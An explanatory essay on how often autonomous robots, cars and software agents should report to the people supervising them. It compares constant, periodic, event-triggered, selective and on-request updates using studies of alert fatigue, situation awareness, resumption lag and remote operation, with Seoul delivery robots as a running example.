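# How often an AI system should report to the people overseeing it: constant, event-triggered and summarised updates

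## The choice between constant and occasional reports

Autonomous systems such as delivery robots, self-driving cars and software agents do most of their work without human control, but a person usually has to monitor them, such as a remote operator, a driver or whoever set the task. Designers can have the system report to that person constantly, at intervals, when something happens, or on request. Choosing between these is a problem in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Frequent reports distract the person from whatever else they are doing, while infrequent reports can leave them unaware of something that needed action.

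A robot delivery service in Seoul has moved from constant monitoring towards event-triggered reports in less than two years. Woowa Brothers, which runs the food-delivery platform Baemin, uses more than 20 small robots to carry orders from a store in the Gangnam district. According to The Korea Times' *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (2026), one remote operator could oversee only two or three robots when the service began in February 2025, and had to watch them continuously. One operator can now oversee more than 20. The company attributes this to a new monitoring system that gives operators a task only when a robot needs help.

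That explanation is probably incomplete. Over the same period, remote interventions per delivery fell to about an eighth of their initial level, while the number of robots per operator rose roughly seven- to tenfold. Nobody can watch twenty robots closely at once, so the change in reporting was surely necessary. But if the robots had still got into trouble as often as the early ones did, the new system would have sent operators about eight times as many tasks for the same number of deliveries.

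### The same ten minutes, reported five ways

Suppose one operator is looking after twenty such robots from 12:00 to 12:10. At 12:02 robot 7 slows down in a crowd and gets clear within half a minute. At 12:04 robot 3 stops on the pavement because a fence around roadworks blocks its only route. The operator will need three minutes to steer it round by remote control. At 12:06 robot 12 reaches its address, but the customer does not come down. The other seventeen travel without trouble.

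(This is a busier spell than most. The Baemin robots cover about 7,000 km a month, and if 99.2 percent of that needs no intervention, the remainder comes to less than 2 km a day for the whole fleet.)

| Way of reporting | What reaches the operator | When the operator learns about robot 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Continuous**: status information appears on a screen or comes from a speaker all the time, whether or not anything has changed | Twenty live camera pictures and a moving map | Whenever the operator's eyes get to that picture, perhaps 12:04, perhaps 12:08 |
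| **Periodic**: reports arrive at fixed intervals of time or of task steps, here every five minutes | A list of all twenty robots at 12:00, 12:05 and 12:10 | 12:05 |
| **Event-triggered**: a message goes out at once whenever a defined event occurs or a measured value crosses a threshold | One message at 12:04 and one at 12:06 | 12:04 |
| **Selective**: for each event the software sends a message now, sends it later or sends none, according to the event's importance and what the person is doing | One message at 12:04, and one about robot 12 at 12:07, when the operator has finished with robot 3 | 12:04 |
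| **On-request access**: status information stays available, but the person sees it only by looking or asking | Nothing, until the operator opens a robot's page | 12:09, if that is when the operator happens to check |

The periodic list does well here partly by luck. If robot 3 had stopped at 12:01, the operator would have heard about it four minutes later instead of one. Robot 7's half-minute delay falls between two reports, so neither shows it. This does no harm here, but it would if the robot had been in the road during the delay.

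What an event-triggered system reports depends on what counts as an event. In the table, a robot's full stop and a missing customer count, but a robot slowing down does not. *The Ballad of the Bots* (2024) describes graded alerts for a person who supervises a team of robots partly by ear. Each robot has a priority level between 0 and 1, which combines its internal "health" with the dangers around it. A medium alert sounds when the level passes 0.5 and a high alert when it passes 0.9. Above 0.95, the high alert gains an extra sound effect so that the operator can hear the situation getting worse.

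However, event-triggered messages arrive regardless of what the operator is doing. The 12:06 message about robot 12 arrives while the operator is steering robot 3 around a fence. Selective reporting, which in theory looks like the best of the five, avoids this, but it needs software that can judge both the event and the operator's state, and somebody has to check those judgments. McFarlane (2002), in *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People*, noted that whoever hands interruptions over to a go-between takes on the new job of supervising it.

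McFarlane's own example is close to the robot case. A person steers an unmanned aircraft while eight software agents search for news that could affect its mission. The agents can interrupt at once ("immediate"), on a timetable such as a 15-minute cycle ("scheduled"), or through a digital assistant that picks the moment ("mediated"). An agent can also announce that it has something and let the person decide when, or whether, to deal with it ("negotiated"). The first three correspond closely to event-triggered, periodic and selective reporting, and the fourth amounts to a short alert followed by on-request access. Continuous reporting has no counterpart because McFarlane was studying interruptions, and a display that stays on need not interrupt anybody.

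### Availability and interruption

How often information is available is different from how often it interrupts people, though discussions of "constant updates" tend to confuse the two. A silent panel on a desk and a voice that never stops both give continuous updates, but a person can ignore the panel for ten minutes and do something else, while the voice interferes with every conversation in the room.

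From early on, Woowa Brothers has given its delivery robot customers constant updates and occasional alerts separately. In *Baemin Introduces an Outdoor Delivery Robot* (2020), the company said that customers could check a robot's current location in the app and would get notifications when it was 100 metres away and when it arrived. For a later service near the COEX mall in Seoul, The Asia Business Daily's *Baemin Delivery Robot Runs on Teheran-ro* lists alerts for the order's receipt, the robot's departure, its estimated arrival and its arrival. Customers could still follow the delivery in real time, but the number of listed alerts had risen from two to four.

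Machines can also collect information far faster than any person would want to hear it. *Serverless Architecture for Service Robot Management System* (2021) describes a robot that guides guests through a building. It sends its location to the management software about every 2 seconds and its battery level every 10, since the battery level changes more slowly. The software keeps the last known values in case the connection drops. Because the updates are stored rather than read aloud, they take up no one's attention until someone looks at them.

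Researchers who study peripheral displays, which people take in from the edge of their attention, have a scale for how much a display interrupts. *Informative Keyboard and its Application to Raise Awareness of Smartphone Use* (2025) describes several of its levels. At "change blind", the display changes without drawing the eye. Above that come "make aware", "interrupt" and "demand action", each of which takes more of the person's attention.

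A single display can move along this scale as circumstances change. *Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes one for computer-use agents, AI programs that operate a computer by clicking and typing on a user's behalf. A small window stays on top of the user's other work and shows a one-sentence summary, a screenshot and a colour. Green means normal progress. The colour turns yellow after more than three errors in a row, orange after more than six and red after more than eight. At red, the software pauses the agent until the user steps in. The user can therefore check progress at any time but is strongly prompted to look only after a run of failures.

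Shop and restaurant staff interviewed for *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) get constant updates about the delivery robots they load with food. One worker who was slow to open a robot's lid said "the app keeps beeping and we get a call". Staff had to follow these alerts in a separate app alongside their till system, and the study describes interrupted attention and added stress.

An interruption can also do serious harm even if it takes only seconds to hear. McFarlane recounts how an air traffic controller interrupted a Northwest Airlines crew's preflight checklist in Detroit with new taxiing instructions and a wind warning. The message was relevant and the crew dealt with it, but they never went back to the checklist. They took off with the flaps wrongly set and crashed. Even unopened messages can disrupt work. *Non-urgent Messages Do Not Jump into My Headset Suddenly!* (2026) cites an experiment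 by Stothart and colleagues in which smartphone notifications made people worse at a task even when they did not touch the phone.

Calm technology, a school of design, holds that a device should take as little attention as it can. *Equanimity in HRI* (Sienkiewicz and Indurkhya, 2026) applies this idea to household robots. It argues that a robot's background activity should become noticeable when the person has to intervene or is already paying attention to the robot. Someone who has just turned to look at a robot can take in a routine update that would have been a nuisance a minute earlier.

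### Situation awareness, workload and overload

Reports exist to give a person situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The standard account comes from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, who divided it into three levels:

1. *Perception*: the operator notices that robot 3 has stopped.
2. *Comprehension*: the operator understands that a fence has closed the pavement and that the robot has no other route.
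3. *Projection*: the operator foresees that the robot will stay there, in the way of pedestrians, until somebody moves it.

*Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) applies the levels of situation awareness (perception, comprehension and projection) to AI systems. The person should know what the system decided, why, and what it will decide the next time a similar situation arises. A report can succeed at one level and fail at the next. Twenty camera pictures give the operator plenty to perceive, but the operator must still work out most of what they mean and nearly all of what will happen next.

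Workload is the share of a person's limited attention and effort that a task takes up. Reading reports is a task, so every report adds some workload, even if it saves work later. Information overload occurs when more information arrives than a person can process, so that their decisions get worse. Workload can be high without information overload. Steering one robot through a dense crowd may occupy an operator completely even when hardly any messages are coming in, and an operator in that position cannot absorb nineteen other status reports.

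The way information is presented matters as well as the amount. *Attune* (2026), a paper on the attention of people who monitor robots remotely, links badly designed interfaces to high workload, poor memory of what happened and misdirected attention. An operator's workload, memory and attention can therefore differ between two screens that show the same facts.

### Who receives the reports

How much an AI system should report to someone depends on what that person can do in response. Atakishiyev and colleagues list passengers, drivers, remote operators, cyclists, bystanders, traffic police and emergency crews among the people who may want information from a self-driving car.

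An operator who must intervene, like the one in Seoul, treats supervision as the main job. Each report takes attention away from the other robots, but a missed report can leave a robot stuck in the road.

A self-driving car may issue a takeover request, a signal that the human driver must resume control. The driver may then have only seconds to work out what is going on. Atakishiyev and colleagues tentatively suggest that perception and comprehension matter more than projection to the users of self-driving cars. That seems right for a passenger but doubtful for a driver who may have to take over, because the driver has to deal with whatever happens next on the road.

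A report helps a passenger who cannot take over the car understand what is happening, and perhaps comforts them, but they cannot act on it. There is seldom a strong reason to interrupt such a passenger, so providing reports on request may be enough. For example, a passenger who wonders why the car has stopped can ask.

Users who delegate a task usually do something else while it runs. Chang and colleagues surveyed 15 users of generative AI tools and observed three experts on computer-use agents at work. Twelve participants turned to other tasks during long or complex jobs, and some kept switching windows to check on the tool. One checked constantly for fear of losing track. Yet the experts also found the agents' feedback overwhelming, which was either dense text or a mixture of screenshots, actions and reasoning. People complained of both too much output and too little sense of progress,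 which suggests that designers cannot solve the problem just by changing how often the system reports.

### The claim that people need alerts, not a running account

A common view in this field is that constant reports are a mistake. Atakishiyev and colleagues put it in a form that is specific enough to examine. Passengers and drivers do not always need explanations, they write, and an unbroken flow of them can overload the driver of a semi-autonomous car and distract from the driver's main duties. They propose alerts at four events instead:

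- the car initiates a decision in autonomous mode;
- driving conditions change substantially;
- the car issues a takeover request;
- a sensor fails.

Their evidence for the overload is a driving study by Koo and colleagues, along with other studies in which people preferred explanations at risky moments. They object to giving the driver, during the trip, a continuous record of what the car did and why, mainly because it would interrupt the driver. They don't object to keeping that record for investigators to go through afterwards.

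The list leaves much undefined. A self-driving car makes decisions all the time, and an alert for every one would give the driver something close to a running commentary again. Software also can't act on "substantially" until someone puts a number on it. Even with clear definitions, the car can send an alert only if it detects the event. *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, by the vehicle-safety specialist Koopman, argues that many robotaxi incidents happen because the car did not detect that it needed to call on a human. Koopman's examples include cars from two robotaxi companies that drove into wet concrete because the construction markings did not look enough like the training data. When no alert arrives, a person who relies on alerts can't tell whether the car has missed a problem or nothing is wrong.

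The claim therefore has two parts, that constant reports do harm and that triggered reports do better, and each needs its own evidence. Constant explanations might well overload a driver, but the same driver might still be worse prepared with four kinds of alert and nothing in between. The type of constant report also matters. An experiment that compares a continuous voice with an occasional alert changes both how often the driver is interrupted and how much the driver learns, so if the voice does badly, a designer learns little about how a quiet display that stays on would do.

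## What too many reports cost, and what too few cost

Every report takes time to read, and the reader then needs more time to get back to what they were doing. When reports come very often, people miss the important ones and get into the habit of dismissing the rest. A supervisor who hears too little loses track of the system and is slow to step in when it fails.

### Reading and resuming

Suppose each of the twenty delivery robots sends its operator a status report once a minute, and reading one takes 4 seconds. An operator who did nothing else would read 15 reports a minute while 20 arrived. After an hour, 300 reports would be waiting, and the operator would be reading reports that were 15 minutes old. In practice, an operator would skip some reports without knowing which were safe to skip.

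If an AI system reports only when certain events occur, its overseers have less to read, but each report interrupts their other work. *Examining the cognitive processes underlying resumption costs in task-interruption contexts* distinguishes interruptions from distractions. People only have to ignore a distraction, such as a loud conversation. An interruption gives them a second task, and they must decide to return to the first one later and remember where they left off. They often forget to return, as the Northwest crew forgot its checklist. When they do return, they usually take longer over the task and make more errors. The delay before they resume it is called the *resumption lag*.

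Suppose an operator oversees twenty robots, each with two reportable events an hour. Each report takes 4 seconds to read, and the operator then needs 20 seconds to resume the interrupted task. The forty reports take 960 seconds, or 27 percent of the hour, which is a lot for short messages, but an operator could manage it.

However, reading takes only 160 of those seconds. The other 800 come from the assumed 20-second lag, and lags measured in the laboratory are far shorter. In *Opportune moments for task interruptions*, people took roughly half a second longer on the first step after an interruption. In *The Impact of a Mnemonic Acronym on Learning*, people carried out a memorised routine whose steps normally took under 3 seconds each. They needed about 2.1 seconds to resume it after a short interruption and 4.2 seconds after a long one.

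| Time to resume after each report | Cost of forty reports an hour | Share of the hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 180 seconds | 5% |
| 2.1 seconds | 244 seconds | 7% |
| 4.2 seconds | 328 seconds | 9% |
| 20 seconds (assumed) | 960 seconds | 27% |
| 60 seconds | 2,560 seconds | 71% |

After an interruption, an operator who looks after moving robots has to recover more than the next step of a routine. *Resuming a Dynamic Task Following Increasingly Long Interruptions* describes a closer match, in which people kept track of certain dots among identical ones. The longer the interruption, the more slowly they resumed and the fewer dots they could still pick out. After 30 seconds away, they identified 2.53 dots on average, only slightly more than the 2.08 expected from guessing. Twenty seconds therefore seems a reasonable guess for how long someone needs to resume when they have to look over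 several robots again, but anyone designing such a system should measure this lag, because the estimate depends on it.

The operator also has to act on some of the events. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, cite earlier research according to which operators should spend no more than 70 percent of their time interacting with the systems they supervise. If reading and resuming count towards that limit, the operator has 26 minutes an hour left for steering robots. That allows eight interventions of three minutes each, the time robot 3 needed at its fence. The arrangement therefore works only if at least four in five of the reported events need no hands-on help, in which case the robots may not have needed to report all of them.

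Grouping reports reduces the number of interruptions. A list of all twenty robots every five minutes takes 80 seconds to read but interrupts the operator only once. With the same 20-second lag, the twelve lists take up 1,200 seconds, or a third of the hour. They contain 240 individual reports, six times as many as the event-triggered arrangement, but take only a quarter more time. Sending them when the operator has just finished something should reduce that time further. However, an event may go unreported for up to five minutes.

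### Routine reports and habituation

Suppose an operator could keep up with all 1,200 of the once-a-minute reports in an hour. If each of the forty events appears in one report, 29 of every 30 reports contain no news. The operator has to work to find the one that does and to decide that the others don't matter. Control rooms have an extreme version of this problem, called an alarm flood, in which alarms arrive faster than anyone can read them.

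The largest body of evidence on people in this position comes from hospitals, where software warns doctors and nurses about risks such as drug allergies. They often dismiss, or "override", these warnings, and researchers call the underlying problem alert fatigue. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, say the concept is poorly defined and distinguish two ways it might arise. One is overload, in which clinicians have too much work or overly complex work, or spend too much effort telling informative alerts from uninformative ones. The other is desensitisation, in which clinicians respond less to an alert the more often they see it.

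A designer would treat overload and desensitisation differently, because only overload is likely to ease on a quiet day. An operator who has dismissed the same "robot has slowed down" message two hundred times will probably dismiss it again even with nothing else to do, so the designer would have to make that message rarer or more often correct.

Override rates are hard to interpret as evidence of habituation. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, a systematic review, describes a study of two large academic medical centres in which clinicians overrode 83.3 percent of drug-allergy alerts in 2004 and 87.6 percent in 2013. Either growing desensitisation or less relevant alerts would produce such a rise, and the review attributes high override rates to alerts that are not specific enough. An override rate also doesn't distinguish between a doctor correctly dismissing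 a useless alert and the same doctor harmfully dismissing a rare good one out of habit.

Some evidence suggests that the number of alerts itself matters. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports a study by Slight and colleagues in British hospitals, in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift described a greater loss of vigilance, and overrode more alerts, than nurses who received fewer than 10. The nurses rated their own vigilance. The study also compared different nurses at a single point in time, so the differences may be due to sicker patients and harder shifts rather than the number of alerts.

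Interviews in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* suggest that people mind the timing and relevance of alerts as well as their number. One clinician dismissed a prompt to update a patient's resuscitation status because it appeared on opening the chart, when the clinician had come with "a very specific goal". The same clinician wanted an alert that the software did not provide, a single message when all of a patient's blood tests were back, because doctors spend so much time wondering whether they are. Such a report would reduce the doctor's workload by removing the need to keep checking. The calculation above left out these savings because it assumed that every report only added work, which is right for reports the reader does not need.

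### Two driving studies often taken for tests of frequency

Atakishiyev and colleagues' main evidence that constant explanations overload drivers is an experiment at Stanford University. Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, had 64 students drive a 12-kilometre course in a simulator, which took about half an hour. The drivers steered and controlled their own speed, but the car braked by itself when something such as debris or a jaywalker suddenly appeared. About a second before it braked, a voice gave one of three messages:

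- "how": "Car is braking."
- "why": "Obstacle ahead."
- both: "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead."

A fourth group heard no message. Each driver belonged to only one group, so the comparison is between sets of sixteen people.

Koo and colleagues recorded six aspects of driving, including collisions, speeding and missed stop signs. The groups differed significantly on only one, how often the car ran over the edge of the road. Drivers who heard only "how" did this 2.81 times on average, and those who heard both parts did it 1.06 times. Without the "how" message, adding "why" made no difference. Koo and colleagues suggest that "Car is braking" on its own made drivers feel that the car was in charge, so they paid less attention even to steering, which the car did not control. That may be right, but with six measures, one difference at the 1 percent level is only moderate evidence. If the measures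 were independent, chance alone would produce at least one such difference about 6 percent of the time.

The drivers' feelings showed the opposite pattern. Those who heard "why" messages accepted the system more, and according to the paper's text, the combined message made people the most anxious. The printed averages appear to contradict this, since the combined message scores 15.57 and the one without "how" scores 11.75 on an index where higher should mean happier. The paper describes the index as an average of ratings out of ten, so neither number can be right as printed. Most likely the paper printed the summed ratings for "anxious", "annoyed" and "frustrated" without reversing them, in which case the text is correct.

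Koo and colleagues attribute the anxiety to overload, but they did not measure workload or vary how often the car spoke. Every driver who heard messages heard one per hazard, so all three versions were event-triggered reports. The experiment therefore can't show that constant explanations overload drivers, or that occasional ones are better. It does show that drivers may dislike the message that goes with their safest driving, which is a problem for anyone who chooses a reporting style by asking users which they prefer.

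A later simulator study, Wang's *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving* (2024), found a similar mismatch in the opposite direction. It tested three voice assistants on 39 drivers, all of whom tried all three. The car alternated between driving itself and handing control to the driver. While the driver was in control, one assistant described a hazard and its consequence: "Static obstacles in your lane ahead, your lane will be blocked in 600 feet." Another described only the hazard, and the third only the consequence. Each spoke eight seconds before the hazard.

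Twenty-one drivers ranked the assistant with the fullest message first, 14 preferred the description alone and four preferred the consequence alone. But drivers took 6.15 seconds to start steering after the fullest message began, compared with 4.89 seconds for the description alone and 4.67 seconds for the consequence alone. Only the difference between the fullest message and the consequence alone was statistically significant. Braking times did not differ significantly, and nobody crashed.

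Wang doubts that the length of the message explains the delay, because the fullest message did not significantly slow braking. That argument is weak, because average braking times were also longest with the fullest message, and the steering gap of about a second and a half is close to the time needed to speak the extra words. Drivers may have listened to the end before steering. If so, a short tone followed by the explanation might remove most of the delay, but not if the extra content itself slows decisions.

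This study, too, varied how much each message contained and kept the number of messages the same, but it gives a small hint about frequency. By the third drive, some participants had got used to the assistants and no longer wanted to hear them. Each drive lasted only 10 to 15 minutes, while a person might hear such a voice on every journey for years.

### The out-of-the-loop problem

The opposite danger is that the system works so well, and reports so little, that its supervisor stops following it. A person who has lost track of an automated process and is slow to take it over is said to be *out of the loop*. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* credits the idea to Endsley and Kiris (1995), among others. Early tests automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that recommends decisions. After the system failed, people with poor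 awareness of the situation took longer to decide what to do.

A person who supervises an automated system watches instead of acting, and so takes in information more passively. They also get different feedback. A driver feels a slippery road through the steering wheel, while a remote operator sees a picture of it. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) also describes complacency, a gradual fall in vigilance, and mind wandering. Over the years, a supervisor may also lose the manual skill, which no report can restore.

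Better automation can make this worse. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* describes an "automation conundrum" in which the more reliable a system becomes, the less likely its supervisor is to notice critical information and intervene effectively. Event-triggered reporting has the same weakness. As the Baemin robots need less help, their operator hears from each one less often, and so knows less about a robot's surroundings when it does call.

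Good results in normal operation can hide a loss of situation awareness. *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* describes an experiment in which people performed better when software proposed a path for them than when they directed it themselves, but their situation awareness was significantly lower. However, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found that better awareness generally goes with better performance, though only moderately. A supervisor may need little awareness until the software goes wrong, and then need a great deal of it within the next minute.

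In Wang's simulator, the car gave drivers 12 seconds' notice of two non-urgent handovers per drive. They took about 7.4 seconds to resume control whichever assistant they had, and a car at 110 km/h travels about 225 metres in that time. These drivers were sitting at the wheel of a car that spoke to them every few minutes. A remote operator starts out knowing less. *Updating our understanding* points out that an operator who joins a car only when it gets stuck must first find out where it is and why it stopped.

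Designers can deal with this in two broad ways. They can keep people more involved throughout, for example by leaving some decisions to them. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored such intermediate levels between manual and automatic control. Or they can accept that the person will lose track and help them catch up quickly. *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* describes two aids for operators who supervise several drones and have just been distracted: a short replay of recent events and a timeline with the main events bookmarked. With a catch-up summary, the system doesn't have to report constantly to somebody who is busy elsewhere. But the operator must have time to read it, which a driver with a few seconds' notice does not.

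### Drift and silence

Some failures have no obvious moment at which to send a report. Mitchell and colleagues contrast sudden breakdowns with what they call sliding degradation, giving the example of a robot with a slightly miscalibrated gyroscope. Its position error grows gradually until the operator happens to attend to that robot again and corrects it. A one-degree heading error would put a delivery robot about 9 metres off course after 500 metres. A trigger that detects sudden changes would never fire, but one that compares the robot's position with its planned route would catch the error, provided the robot can measure its position without relying on the faulty gyroscope.

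Periodic reports can reveal drift only if they show how a value has changed. An operator who sees "2 metres off route" and, five minutes later, "4 metres off route" may find each acceptable and forget the first by the time the second arrives.

Besides leaving open whether the robot has missed a problem, as the robotaxis did with the wet concrete, silence may mean that the robot has lost power or its network connection and can't report anything. (Passengers in a quiet self-driving car have a similar problem.)

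Engineers commonly detect a dead link with a *heartbeat*, a tiny message that the robot sends at fixed intervals to show that it is still running. Software monitors these messages so that a person doesn't have to, and raises an alert if they stop. For example, if a robot sends a heartbeat every 10 seconds and the software waits until three in a row are missing, the operator hears about a dead link 20 to 30 seconds after it fails, and otherwise hears nothing.

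Waiting for three missed heartbeats in a row delays an alert slightly but avoids many false alarms. Twenty robots send 7,200 heartbeats an hour. If the network loses 1 percent of these at random, alerting the operator to every missing one would cause 72 interruptions an hour. Three losses in a row from the same robot would occur about once in six days. Real losses cluster, for instance when a robot passes through a spot with poor reception, so three in a row would happen more often than this, but waiting can still greatly reduce interruptions.

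| What has happened | What the operator notices with alerts only | What a heartbeat adds |
|---|---|---|
| All is well | Nothing | Nothing; the messages keep arriving |
| The robot has not detected a problem | Nothing | Nothing; the messages keep arriving |
| The robot or its link is dead | Nothing | An alert within about half a minute |

The heartbeat addresses only the last case, and even there it shows just that the part of the software sending it still works. A robot with a frozen camera could keep sending normal heartbeats. A better heartbeat includes evidence of useful work, such as the time of the latest camera picture or the distance travelled since the last message. To find problems the robot can't detect, the operator needs an independent source of information, such as a second sensor, a call from a member of the public, or an occasional look at the camera.

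The guide robot's regular location updates would serve as a heartbeat if the software detected when they stopped. But unless the screen shows how old the stored status information is, a robot that stopped reporting ten minutes ago looks the same as one that is standing still.

### Asking questions to keep supervisors engaged

A supervisor can have plenty of information on a screen and still not think about it. Kim, Borst and Mulder (2022), in *Situation Awareness Prompts*, tried to prevent this by questioning people as they supervised a simulated air traffic control system. The system guided about a dozen aircraft at a time through a block of airspace. Every 100 seconds, a box beside the radar screen showed a yes-or-no question, and the person had 30 seconds to answer. Some questions were simple, such as whether a particular aircraft was a heavy type. Harder ones required people to think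 ahead, for example to judge whether one aircraft needed to overtake another to avoid a conflict with a third.

After either 7 or 29 minutes of supervision, the automation failed, an alarm sounded and the participants had to direct the aircraft themselves. Their workload jumped, as expected, but after 29 minutes it jumped less for those who had been answering the harder questions. That group did not control the traffic significantly better on any of the three measures used: the distance between aircraft, the time spent under a collision warning and the number of commands given.

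The experiment had eight participants, four staff and four students at Delft University of Technology, and none was a professional controller. With so few people, it could easily have missed a real improvement in control. It also compared harder questions with easier ones and had no condition without questions, so it can't show that asking questions is better than asking none. An alarm announced the failure, so the experiment did not test whether the questions helped anyone notice one.

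The questions also take up to 30 percent of a supervisor's time (30 seconds in every 100), slightly more than the forty interruptions in the robot example. Kim and colleagues concluded that the tool was probably too distracting for operational use and might do better in training. Participants who had experienced an early failure found the tool both more useful and more annoying.

### Workload and awareness

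On average, awareness falls as workload rises, but a designer can't reliably infer one from the other. In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024) studied people operating unmanned vehicles on an inspection task for a space station. Their situation awareness fell by about 20 percent as workload rose.

Surprisingly, only about one in five participants showed the expected relationship between awareness and both measures of workload. The researchers had measured workload by asking people about it and by giving them a secondary task, which people do worse when the main job leaves them little spare attention. For half the participants, awareness was related to only one of these measures, and for another 30 percent it was related to neither.

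If operators feel less busy after a designer cuts the number of reports, that does not show that they know what is going on. Some may use the spare attention to watch the robots, but others will let their minds wander. In the out-of-the-loop problem, operators have both low workload and low awareness, even if lower workload goes with higher awareness on average.

In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested whether reports can raise awareness without raising workload. Eighteen people monitored a simulated self-driving car or drone as up to three other vehicles suddenly converged on it. They watched four camera views, wore a vest that vibrated for a second at a spot corresponding to each approaching vehicle, or had both. The cameras amount to continuous reporting and the vibrations to event-triggered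 reporting, although a sound also announced the start of the danger in every condition.

The awareness score rose both when the vest was added to the cameras and when it replaced them. For the drone, the average score went from about 16 with cameras alone to 21.5 with either arrangement that included the vest. Workload did not change significantly, but the study had little power to detect a change, so a modest increase remains possible. The vest also never missed a hazard, because the program that launched the hazards also triggered the vibrations. A vest in real use would not have that advantage.

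The drone was harder to monitor than the car, with lower awareness and higher workload. Hazards could come from above and below, and from 14 positions instead of eight. But the awareness score exaggerates the difference. It adds participants' ratings of their own understanding and available attention, then subtracts their rating of the situation's demands, so a more demanding situation lowers the score even if the person knows just as much. Participants also rated their understanding lower for the drone, so the formula doesn't explain the whole difference.

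Wang and colleagues also report that workload correlated with situational demand in every condition, with coefficients from 0.55 to 0.90. Both are ratings of how taxing the task felt, so a correlation is expected and is not evidence of a link between workload and awareness.

### Where a supervisor's delay comes from

Mitchell and colleagues offer a more practical way of setting the two costs against each other. They look at the time that a vehicle spends waiting for a human to put something right, and divide it into three parts:

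- **Interaction**: the operator is working on this vehicle's problem.
- **Queueing**: the operator is busy with another vehicle.
- **Lost awareness**: the operator does not realise that the vehicle needs help.

In the ten minutes described earlier, robot 12 queued from 12:06 to 12:07 while the operator steered robot 3 round the fence. Under on-request access, robot 3 waited from 12:04 to 12:09 because of lost awareness. More reports can shorten waits caused by lost awareness, but reading them takes time, which may lengthen the other two kinds of wait.

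The number of robots one person can handle is the time a robot can safely run unattended, divided by the time the operator needs to deal with it, plus one. If robots run for 27 minutes between problems and each problem takes three minutes, an operator can handle 27 ÷ 3 + 1 = 10. Mitchell and colleagues add to the denominator the time a robot waits because the operator is busy with another robot or hasn't noticed the problem. If each problem goes unnoticed for a minute and a half on average, the number drops to 27 ÷ 4.5 + 1 = 7.

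If more frequent reports eliminate that minute and a half but add half a minute of reading per problem, the operator can handle 27 ÷ 3.5 + 1, or between eight and nine robots, which is a clear gain. If the reports add a minute and a half of reading, the gain disappears. The formula is crude because it treats all robots and problems as alike, but it expresses the time lost to too many reports and to too few in the same unit.

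Mitchell and colleagues tested their division of waiting time on 12 people, each of whom supervised four simulated military drones during two half-hour missions. Operators' loss of awareness accounted for 63 percent of the waiting time in the easier mission and 72 percent in the one with more changes of plan. The share due to queueing rose from 5 percent in the easier mission to 11 percent in the other. Operators whose drones lost more time to unawareness tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.89.

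Both results are probably somewhat inflated. The researchers counted any wait that fitted neither of the other descriptions as lost awareness, so some of those waits may have had other causes. A missed target also both lowered the score and added 30 seconds of waiting time, so the two were linked by the way they were measured. Even so, lost awareness outweighed queueing by more than six to one in the harder mission.

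This is awkward for advocates of constant reporting, because the operators had constant reports. A map and status displays showed all four drones throughout, but nothing made the operators check the displays in time. They still left drones circling over targets because they had forgotten to give the next command, or let drones fly into danger that was visible on the map.

A richer display did not help either. One group of three operators had a timeline that shaded the periods when they would be overloaded and let them see what would happen if they postponed a target. In the harder mission, this group scored significantly worse than the group with the most automation. Its members kept requesting postponements to tidy the later schedule, often without considering the effect on the targets after that. Although the shading did not interrupt them, it drew their attention to problems many minutes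 away while drones that needed an immediate command waited.

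## Constant, triggered and selective reporting compared

The driving studies by Koo and colleagues and by Wang kept the number of messages the same, so they can't settle how often a car should report. Four other experiments compared ways of reporting more directly, testing windscreen graphics, speech, coloured light and an information panel with passengers, drivers and pilots. None found an arrangement that was better in every respect, and the light and panel experiments used labels that don't quite match what they compared.

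### Showing passengers what the car has detected

Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023), in *What and When to Explain?*, tested visual explanations on passengers in real cars on the road. Mixed-reality equipment added computer graphics to the passengers' view, as though the windscreen were a display. There were three kinds of graphics:

- *Perception* graphics marked out the buses, bicycles, pedestrians and other objects that the software had recognised.
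- *Attention* graphics were a heat map of dangerous areas, produced by a neural network trained on data from car crashes.
- The third kind combined the two.

Each kind either stayed on throughout or appeared only when there was a risk. MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, whose director was one of the researchers, reports seven display conditions in total, so the seventh was presumably a ride without graphics. In *Human-centric Intelligibility for Automated Vehicles*, Kim and Kim (2025) call the team's road-testing set-up a Wizard-of-Oz platform. In this method, a hidden person drives while the passengers believe the car is driving itself.

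The perception graphics improved passengers' trust, situation awareness and sense of safety without adding cognitive burden, even though they didn't explain the car's actions. According to MIT CSAIL, passengers were less anxious and trusted the car more when these graphics stayed on all the time. This is evidence that constant information doesn't always overload people.

The combined graphics also raised passengers' confidence in the car's decisions when they appeared only occasionally, so the findings don't show that everything should stay on. Kim and colleagues suggest using the estimated traffic risk to time explanations, particularly when passengers have more information than they can cope with. The right frequency therefore seems to depend on how much there is to take in each time.

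The perception graphics added no burden, probably because they required almost no reading or searching. A passenger who looks at a cyclist and sees the cyclist marked learns at a glance that the car has detected them. Because the mark is on the cyclist, the passenger does not have to decode a symbol or look down at a screen. Passengers also have more attention to spare than a driver because they are not driving.

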